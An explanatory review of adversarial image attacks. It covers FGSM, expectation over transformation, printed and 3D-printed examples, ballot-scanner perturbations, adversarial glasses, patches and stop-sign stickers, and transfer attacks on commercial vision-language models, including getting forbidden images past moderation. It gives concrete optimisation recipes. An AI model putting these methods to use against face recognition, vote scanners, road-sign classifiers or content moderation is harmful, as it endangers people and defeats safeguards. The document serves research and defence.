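# Did imperceptible-perturbation attacks matter outside the laboratory?

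## Small perturbations and the threat model built on them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known kind, someone alters a photograph so slightly that a person comparing it with the original notices no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers have been making such pictures since 2013, and many papers on defending against them cite security risks, such as cars misreading road signs or face recognition systems admitting the wrong person. Whether those concerns are justified depends on what the laboratory experiments found and the conditions under which the findings hold.

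An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for every possible label. Models trained on the standard ImageNet collection of photographs have a thousand labels. The classifier then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and outputs the most probable label.

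*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change too small to alter what a picture shows can still change the label a neural network gives it. The researchers took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier output that label for x + r, with every pixel value kept inside its legal range. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used an optimisation routine that kept both r and the model's loss small. The loss measures how far the output is from a chosen label, in this case the wrong one. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, including AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time. In one set of randomly chosen examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though the originals were ordinary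 photographs of other things. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, a person could hardly read them, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06, computed for the particular classifier, reduced accuracy to zero.

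### Norms, epsilon and the standard game

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and a norm measures its size as a single number. For example, suppose an image has only four values, each on the 0-to-255 scale, and someone raises the first by 3, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the other two alone. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, which is 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The L0 norm, which is usually called a norm though it isn't strictly one, is the number of values that changed, which is 2.

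The three norms can differ greatly on a full-sized picture. Shifting all 150,528 values by 4, some up and some down, gives an L-infinity norm of 4, an L2 norm of about 1,552 and an L0 norm of 150,528. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity norm of 255, an L2 norm of about 442 and an L0 norm of 3. A tight L-infinity limit therefore allows a faint grain over the whole picture but rules out a single white dot, while a tight L0 limit does the reverse. The limits quoted from here on are L-infinity limits.

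A perturbation is norm-bounded if its size stays within a fixed limit, which the literature calls epsilon (ε). Around this limit the field built a threat model, that is, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found much the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker does not choose the picture. He receives a random one that the classifier gets right, and he may add any perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. In an untargeted attack he wins if the output is wrong in any way; in a targeted attack he needs one particular wrong label. Formally, he looks for

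δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss and y the true label. The defender's result is robust accuracy, the share of random test images that the model still labels correctly after the attacker has done his worst. Gilmer and colleagues set the rules out largely in order to object that they fit no real attacker's situation.

Researchers still measure robustness this way. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. It compares models trained to resist attack, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 64% on ImageNet.

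### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a plain weighted sum of the pixel values,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and an attacker who wants to lower s may change each value by at most ε. His best move is to subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel value then lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight. Nothing cancels, and the total shift is

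ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. This example assumes that they run from 0 to 1, that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001 (an invented figure), and that ε is 4/255, or about 0.0157. Changing a typical value by ε moves the score by only 0.0000157. Together, the changes to all the values move it by 0.0157 × 150.5, or about 2.36. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", a picture that starts at +1 ends at −1.36. Under the usual conversion into probabilities, the classifier goes from 73% for cat to 80% for dog.

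The same sum shows why random noise is so much weaker. If the signs are random, most of the small shifts cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical total is about 0.006, some 388 times smaller. Large images are also more exposed than small ones because they have more values to shift. A greyscale image of a digit, 28 by 28 pixels, has only 784 values, and with weights of the same size its score would move by only 0.012.

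A deep network is not a weighted sum. Close to a given picture, though, one can approximate it by one, with the gradient in the place of the weights: for each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. This is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every input value moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, a computation that training already performs. In its famous example, the classifier GoogLeNet labels a panda as a gibbon after a change that Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

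Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, ran the method on 50,000 ImageNet pictures against a later classifier, Inception v3. At the smallest limit they tried, ε = 2 out of 255 brightness levels, it roughly halved the accuracy. They also applied the method repeatedly, changing values by one brightness level at a time and pulling back any that strayed more than ε from the original. This version fooled the classifier more often and damaged the picture less.

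It is less clear how well the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found markedly more non-linearity along the fast-gradient direction than along random ones, whereas the original explanation assumed there would be almost none. The attack works, and the arithmetic shows how small changes can add up to a large one, but neither fact establishes that the attack works for the reason its inventors gave.

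### What the attacker knows

The original search and the fast gradient method both need the model's gradient, so they are white-box attacks, where the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters. Someone attacking another person's product rarely has that. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. The attacker can send many queries and adjust the input, or build the example on their own model and hope that it also fools the target, which is called transfer.

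Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer, and the effect was less dramatic than its reputation suggests. They split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained networks of the same design on each half. Examples built for the first network made the second err 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Strong transfer required larger perturbations. When they increased the size from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%.

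An attacker who makes smaller changes to an image still succeeds less often. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used freely available image encoders to build altered images, then sent them to commercial models that answer questions about pictures. They aimed to make each model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a limit of 4/255, it succeeded at most 20% of the time against any of the GPT-6 models in the test, but still 57% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.7.

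### What a person sees

So it matters whether a change of 16/255 is visible. Kurakin and colleagues thought changes up to that size looked like a little noise, "if perceived at all", but this was their own impression. Researchers who have asked other people have got varied answers.

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people compare original images with altered versions side by side. Their average rating stayed below "perceptible but not annoying" for changes up to 8/255, but was most of the way to "perceptible and annoying" at 16/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people bird photographs and asked whether each had been altered. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted changes of 4/255 more than half the time and 8/255 more than 80% of the time.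 Yet participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues, who also knew what they were looking for, picked out only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

Part of the gap between 80% and 27% at the same ε probably comes from the set-up. Redgrave and Czajka first showed people an example of a heavily altered picture, then showed them every bird five times, once unaltered. The attacks also differed, and two perturbations with the same limit can look quite different. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural experiment that pixel norms match poorly with what people judge to be just noticeable. As a rough guide, a change of 4/255 looks like faint grain, which a forewarned viewer often notices but a casual one probably doesn't. A change of 16/255 is clear next to the original, but without the original for comparison, the altered picture is easy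 to mistake for a noisy photograph.

An undefended classifier is still vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations from a white-box attacker. On the same kind of bird photographs, Redgrave and Czajka measured a standard network at 74% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% at ε = 1/255, a change that people almost never see. An attacker without access to the model has to make more visible changes.

A change is imperceptible if a person comparing the picture with the original does not notice it. It is inconspicuous if a person can notice it but is unlikely to become suspicious. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, remark that an observer might well attribute such a perturbation to an imaging artefact. Other alterations are plainly visible, such as a garish printed pattern fixed to a road sign. An inconspicuous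 change can exceed ε, since a small sticker can alter the pixels it covers by any amount. An experiment with stickers is therefore poor evidence about imperceptible changes, though people often cite it as such.

### Three questions

In all the experiments so far, the attacker set each pixel value and the model received the file unaltered. An attacker who prints the pattern on a sign lacks that control, because the printer, distance, angle and light all alter what the camera records. The first question is therefore whether anyone can build the attack in the physical world. The second is whether it defeats a product on sale. A classifier in a car or checkpoint is one component among several, so mislabeling single images (model-level success) may not change what the whole product does (system-level success). The third is whether anyone has used the attack to do harm. Laboratory work can answer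 the first question and tests on purchased products the second, but only records of what attackers have done can answer the third.

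## Laboratory experiments with printed images and 3D-printed objects

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test whether small perturbations still cause a classifier to make errors after the images are printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, with full knowledge of its parameters, using changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Then they printed the altered pictures, photographed the pages and ran the classifier on the photographs.

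### Photographs of printed pages

The researchers printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and pointed roughly straight at the page. Each sheet carried several pairs of original and altered pictures, with a QR code in every corner. Software found the codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. When it missed a code, the researchers discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the pictures. They did not adapt the perturbations to the printer or the camera.

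The experiments compared three attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes the picture in one step, and the basic iterative attack repeats that method in smaller steps, 20 of them when ε is 16. The least-likely-class attack also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. It aims to make the classifier mistake a dog for an aeroplane, for example, rather than for another breed of dog.

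For each attack and each ε, the researchers ran two tests of 102 pictures each. The average case used random pictures. The prefiltered case used only pictures that the classifier got right in the original file and got wrong, with at least 80% confidence, in the altered file. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose the picture and test the attack on their own computer before printing it.

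Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate to measure how often printing and photographing a picture undoes an attack. Among pictures that the classifier gets right in the original but wrong in the altered file, the rate is the share that it gets right again when the altered picture is printed and photographed. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 original pictures, and the attack makes it misjudge 50 of those 80. If it correctly recognises 20 of those 50 from photographs of the printed altered pictures, the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%.

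Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell by 1 to 11 percentage points after they were printed and photographed, so the fair comparison for a photographed attack is a photographed original. The accuracies below are for the random pictures.

| Attack | ε | Original, photo | Altered, file | Altered, photo | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
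| One-step | 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| One-step | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| One-step | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 72.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
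| Least-likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 8 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

At ε = 16, the one-step attack lost almost none of its effect when the pictures were printed and photographed. It was more effective on the prefiltered pictures, where it cut accuracy on the photographs to 5.1%. The least-likely-class attack was the strongest on digital files but the weakest on prints. At ε = 4 it reduced accuracy on the files to 9.8%, yet accuracy on the photographs was only one point lower than on the originals. Each row of results covers only about a hundred pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

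Several details make the best result less alarming. A change of 16/255 (ε = 16) is visible when the image is placed next to the original. At ε = 2, which people seldom notice, the one-step attack lowered accuracy on photographs by only 11 points. The figures also count any label except the exact right one as an error, and ImageNet has many similar classes, such as several breeds of sled dog. At ε = 16, the right label was still among the classifier's first five guesses for 67.7% of the photographs of images altered by the one-step attack.

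### Why the cruder attack survived

The one-step attack changes every pixel value by the full ε. An iterative attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, for the exact pixel values it has reached. This produces a finer pattern, in which some values change by less than ε and the effect depends on many small changes working in combination. Printing and photography disturb that combination. If one pixel rises by 4 levels and its neighbour falls by 4, a slight blur that averages the two erases both changes. A coarser pattern of larger changes partly remains after the same blur.

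Kurakin and colleagues offered this as a likely explanation, and two of their other results fit it. In the first, they used a computer to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 altered pictures at ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast, which leave the pattern in place, destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and image compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. The second result, from the prefiltered pictures, is stronger evidence. For the basic iterative attack at ε = 16, the destruction rate was 60% on prefiltered pictures and 40% on random ones, even though the attacks on prefiltered pictures had fooled the classifier with high confidence. The extra confidence apparently came from fine adjustments that the camera could not preserve.

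None of the three attacks accounted for the camera, so the figures are a lower limit on what a better attack could do. The figures also come from photographs taken nearly straight on.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed perturbed stop signs and drove a car with a camera towards them. The object detector, a model that locates and labels things in a scene, rarely mislabelled the altered signs. From one angle, at a distance of about 20 centimetres, it consistently labelled a sign as a toilet. The test provides little evidence about longer distances, because at 1.5 metres the detector also missed the unaltered printed signs.

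The same researchers made a more general objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which criticised a different experiment, on altered road signs. They argued that cropping each photograph to the sign and resizing it before classification, as that experiment did, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The QR codes used by Kurakin and colleagues do much the same thing.

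### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed the objection about viewpoint by including changes in viewpoint in the search for adversarial examples. An ordinary attack searches for an altered image that fools the model when shown without further distortion. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for one that fools the model on average over many random distortions.

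The attacker first chooses a target label y and a set of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise, with a probability for each. Then he looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to the target label after the transformation. The second term penalises visible changes. In it, d is the colour difference between the transformed altered image and the transformed original, measured on a scale where equal distances look about equally large to a person, and λ is the weight given to that difference.

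The logarithm penalizes failure at any one viewpoint. Suppose there are only two viewpoints, front and side. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average log probability of −2.31. A pattern that gives it 0.6 from both has an average of −0.51. The search ranks the second pattern higher, although its probability from the front is much lower.

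Nobody can average over every possible rotation, so at each step the computer draws a random batch of transformations, applies them to the current image, and calculates how to change each pixel value to raise the average for that batch. It changes the values slightly, clips them to their valid range, and repeats the process with a new batch.

For a solid object, the attacker alters the texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around the shape. Each transformation then includes drawing the object in a random pose. This step is easy to differentiate because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the drawing is a weighted mixture of points on the texture plus a constant. If x is the texture, the drawing is Mx + b, where M holds the weights and b the background. Suppose a pixel takes 0.7 of its colour from texture point A and 0.3 from point B. If brightening that pixel by one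 unit would raise the "rifle" score by 10, brightening A by one unit raises it by 7 and brightening B by one unit raises it by 3. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses, with at least 8 new ones each time, and recomputed M and b for every new pose.

For objects that they meant to print, they also simulated changes in lighting and errors in printing. The light ranged from half to double strength. Each colour channel could be off by up to 30%, with a further offset, because their colour 3D printer was inaccurate and its errors varied from print to print. The object could turn to any angle, but the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units.

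### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested their method in simulation with 200 textures, made for ten objects with twenty random target labels each. They checked each texture in 100 random poses. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label 83.4% of the time and the correct label 1.1% of the time. The success rate varied between textures, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

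The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier recognised unaltered prints every time. It labelled the altered turtle a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, something else in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the altered baseball an espresso, its target, in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and recognised the ball in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target: revolver or holster for the turtle, coffee or bakery for the baseball.

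The experiment tested only two objects, from whatever viewpoints the photographer happened to choose. But the classifier mislabelled 188 of the 200 photographs, too many to be an accident of camera angle, and the turtle showed that a change of viewpoint does not always defeat a physical attack.

This robustness made the changes more visible, because an attack that must survive more distortions needs a larger perturbation. EOT as Athalye and colleagues used it has no fixed ε, only the penalty. The average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the simulated 3D objects as for flat pictures. Athalye and colleagues judged many of their examples imperceptible but found the changes in others noticeable, and they required only that a person could still clearly identify the object. They thought a more accurate printer would have allowed smaller changes. The turtle is therefore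 poor evidence about imperceptible changes, although it is good evidence about viewpoint.

### A perturbation of 4/255 on paper

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, returned to flat pages and kept the perturbation small. EOT relies on approximations of what a printer and camera might do to an image, which makes a larger perturbation necessary. Xu and colleagues instead used the real printer and camera at every step of the search.

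The difficulty is that an attacker needs a gradient, and there is no formula for a printer or a camera to differentiate. Their way around this is a straight-through estimator. Let d stand for the whole chain of printing, photographing and cropping. Whatever comes out of it equals what went in plus some difference C:

d(x + δ) = (x + δ) + C

The attacker prints the current image, photographs it and gives the photograph to the model, so the loss is measured on a real photograph. To compute the gradient, he treats C as a constant, which means assuming that any change to a pixel in the file changes the photograph by the same amount. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the file and 130 in the photograph. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker changes the file to 101 and prints again. The new photograph may show 131 or 133, but the pixel has almost certainly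 moved in the right direction, and the attacks that Xu and colleagues used need only the direction.

In one experiment, researchers printed six ImageNet pictures per page on an office laser printer and photographed the page with a hand-held iPhone. The classifier, ResNet-50, recognised five of the six unaltered pictures from the photograph. An ordinary 12-step attack at ε = 4/255 fooled it on all six digital files, but it still recognised three of them on paper. When the attack used the straight-through estimator, the classifier recognised none of the printed pictures at 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, and two at 2/255. Even with the estimator, the one-step attack needed 16/255 to fool the classifier on all six printed pictures.

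The result rests on only six pictures. The classifier got one wrong without any attack, so at 4/255 the whole advantage over the ordinary attack is three pictures. The same gap at 8/255 makes chance a less likely explanation, but it comes from the same six pictures. The attacker also had the model's parameters and needed a new printout and photograph for every step, 113 of each over the whole experiment. A real attacker would therefore need a copy of the model, and a printer and camera that behave like those used in the attack. The perturbations seem to depend on that equipment, since the model recognised three of the six 4/255 files when Xu and colleagues gave it the files directly, without printing. The method also assumes that each pixel in the cropped photograph lines up with the same pixel in the file, and they found that their cropping did not always achieve this.

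The researchers called the changes "imperceptible" based on their own judgement. Viewers who know to look for changes of 4/255 often notice them on a screen, but a casual viewer of a laser print would probably miss them.

They also tried the idea on a patch, but only in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a rectangular picture of a city in 20 still scenes and perturbed only that picture. The target was a detector of vehicles and pedestrians, scored by average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. A report counted as right if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The score was 43.29% with the unaltered picture, and fell to 33.20% when the picture was perturbed by 2/255, 17.12% at 4/255 and 4.22% at 8/255. At 8/255 the detector missed 436 objects, up from 306, and reported 110 that weren't there, up from 15.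 The estimator had access to the simulator's own images throughout, and nothing was printed. *IAP* (2025) describes a small physical test of patches designed to be hard to see, with an average success rate of 70% on five kinds of object, using five images of each.

### Larger tests on ballots

The largest recent tests of printed perturbations concern American ballot papers. A voter fills in a bubble next to a name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as blank or marked. A dishonest or hacked printing firm could add a faint pattern to blank bubbles so that the scanner reads them as votes. Classifying bubbles is simpler than telling a thousand kinds of object apart, and a printed pattern should survive a document scanner more easily than a hand-held phone camera, because the scanner's distance, angle and light hardly vary.

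Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six classifiers and attacked 500 blank bubbles at ε = 16/255, a change they judged imperceptible on paper. Given the files, all six classifiers misread every bubble. After printing and scanning, the results split:

| Classifier | Altered blank bubbles read correctly after printing |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0% |
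| CaiT | 13.6% |
| Twins | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 96.2% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% |

The linear classifier misread about 15% of printed blanks even when they were unaltered. Printing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on most of the other classifiers. A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which disrupts a perturbation made of slight differences in shade. As in the first experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack did not account for printing, so an attacker who did might have more success.

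In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 144,000 printed examples. They used four classifiers, six attacks, six sizes of perturbation and 1,000 bubbles. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so an accuracy of 50% can mean that a classifier reads every blank bubble as a vote. They also asked six election-security experts to look at printed examples and say how large a change would go unnoticed.

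The experts most often set the limit for an L-infinity attack at 16/255. At that size, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 misread every digital image but read every printed bubble correctly. Accuracy on printed bubbles was 54% for CaiT and 58% for the linear classifier. But for CaiT, whose attack pattern was easier to see, the experts had set stricter limits of 4/255 or 8/255, and at 8/255 its accuracy on printed bubbles was 97%.

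An attack that limits the L1 norm, the sum of all the changes, survived better. It can alter some pixels strongly if it leaves most alone. At the L1 limit that five of the six experts chose for CaiT, accuracy on printed bubbles fell to 74.6%, which would mean that about half the blank bubbles were misread if all the errors fell on blanks. This is firmer evidence than six photographs that a printed change can be both hard to see and effective, because the sample is far larger and people other than the attackers set the limit. The effect also depended heavily on the classifier. At the general L1 limit, which is five times as large, ResNet-20 still read 97% of the printed bubbles correctly. Neither team tested a classifier from a real voting machine.

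### Unknown models, distance and motion

Imperceptible physical attacks are therefore possible, but the clearest cases involve a flat page, a camera or scanner used under favorable conditions, and an attacker who has the model's parameters.

Some evidence suggests that printed attacks transfer to models the attacker has not seen. Kurakin and colleagues printed several altered pictures, pointed a phone at them and found that a classification app with a different model mislabelled them too. They showed this live at a hacking contest but did not measure how often it worked. Digital attacks now transfer to commercial products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacks built on freely available image models succeeded 22% to 100% of the time against six models, in tests of disguising people's identities and getting forbidden images past moderation. The ballot results suggest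 that success on digital files is a poor guide to how many of those attacks would still work when printed.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing movement. It used EOT to design textures for 3D-printed objects that a robot arm had to pick up and place. The target was a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The view changes through hundreds of frames during a task, so a texture that works from only one angle is of little use. In trials with a real arm, the robot failed about 67% of the time with these textures, compared with 50% to 57% with a flat patch that also used EOT. These rates measure the behavior of the whole robot, not just whether a model mislabels a photograph.

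However, the textures were not especially subtle. Chen and colleagues tested limits on the changes ranging from 16/255 to 64/255, and stronger changes caused more failures. They measured transfer between models only in simulation. Textures made for one open model, OpenVLA, caused failure rates of 28% to 44% on two models from another family, which otherwise failed at most about 7% of the time. Textures made for those two models caused failure rates of 65% to 75%.

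Tabletop experiments also cover only a small range of viewing conditions. A camera on a moving car first sees an object from far away, when the object covers few pixels and most of a fine pattern has blurred into a single colour. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that most physical studies test a handful of separate viewpoints or distances, and do not trace how an attack's success changes across the whole range that a real scene would produce. There is even less evidence for the smallest perturbations. Combining Xu and colleagues' method with EOT might make a change of 4/255 work from several angles, but they left that to future research.

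## Laboratory experiments with patches, stickers and clothing

Printing and photographing an imperceptible pattern can introduce errors many times larger than the pattern itself. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face recognition network in every attempt when they could change every pixel of a face in a digital photograph. The average change was 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, whereas printing a perturbation and scanning it back in caused an average error of 22.9. The researchers thought it was probably impossible to alter a real face so precisely, so they put a visible pattern on glasses, which people commonly wear.

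### Printed glasses

The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and within that area the attack could use any colour. The researchers printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, for about 22 cents, and stuck it to real frames. They attacked two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

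Dodging, where the network mistakes the wearer for anyone else, was the easier goal. It succeeded in at least 97% of photographs for five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the normal-sized frames never worked, but larger ones covering 10% of the image worked 80% of the time. The researchers suspected that this network associated glasses with that wearer, the only person in its training set who wore them.

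Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the system also required a minimum confidence, the success rates of those two fell to zero, and one of the other four fell from 88% to 48%.

To find the pattern r, the computer minimised

[sum over photographs x of loss(x + r, target)] + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

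The first part makes one pattern work on many photographs of the wearer. The other two penalize patterns that would not survive printing and photography, with weights κ₁ and κ₂.

TV, or total variation, is the smoothness penalty. For each pixel, the computer takes the difference from the pixel below and from the pixel to the right, squares both, adds them and takes the square root. If a pixel has the value 100 and those neighbours are 103 and 104, it contributes √(9 + 16), or 5. If both neighbours are 200, it contributes about 141. Cameras record sharp jumps badly, so the penalty steers the search towards gradual changes of colour.

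The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 printable colours. A pixel's penalty is the product of its distances from all 30 colours, so the penalty is zero if the pixel matches any of them. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a printer can produce only 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 has no penalty, while a pixel of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07.

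### A patch for any scene

Each pair of glasses was made for one person's face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that anyone could print and place in any scene. They dropped the limit on the size of the change altogether and let the patch replace part of the picture. Their search is a version of expectation over transformation that also averages over different photographs and positions. It looks for the patch p that maximises

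average over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

where A takes the patch, rotates and scales it by t, and pastes it onto photograph x at position l.

"Adversarial Patch" (2017) describes a patch optimised against five ImageNet classifiers at once to make them label images "toaster". In the paper's best-known demonstration, VGG16, one of the five, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a single scene, but the researchers also pasted patches digitally onto random photographs, 400 for each patch size. These patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, though they had to be fairly large to work reliably. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app whose model the researchers had not used to optimise it, but only when it filled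 much of the picture.

Brown and colleagues thought the patch exploited the way classifiers learn. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the classifier learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real object. By this reasoning, an object detector, which labels each object separately, should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana. Making a detector report something that isn't there is called an appearing attack. A different method would be needed for a hiding attack, in which the detector misses a real object.

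### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs. An attacker can stick things to a sign but has no control over the trees or sky behind it. They therefore added a mask to the search, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask keeps it where the mask is one and removes it elsewhere. If the perturbation of four pixels is (3, −4, 5, 2) and the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0), the result is (0, −4, 5, 0). The full search minimises

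λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over x of J(f(x + T(M · δ)), y*)

Here M is the mask, δ the perturbation and y* the sign the attacker wants the classifier f to output. J is the loss, and T shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign in each photograph x. The photographs included real ones taken from different distances and angles, because the researchers thought simulated changes might miss physical effects.

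The mask also determines what the change looks like. To find where the classifier was most vulnerable, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then put a mask shaped like graffiti over those places and ran the search again. The resulting stickers were plainly visible, but the researchers expected people to ignore them as ordinary vandalism, so the change was inconspicuous at best.

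"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested two classifiers built for the study: LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German ones. In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). In the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label, which for the stop sign was a speed limit.

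| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, stickers imitating graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stop sign, black and white "abstract art" stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, "abstract art" stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, poster with altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | not tested |

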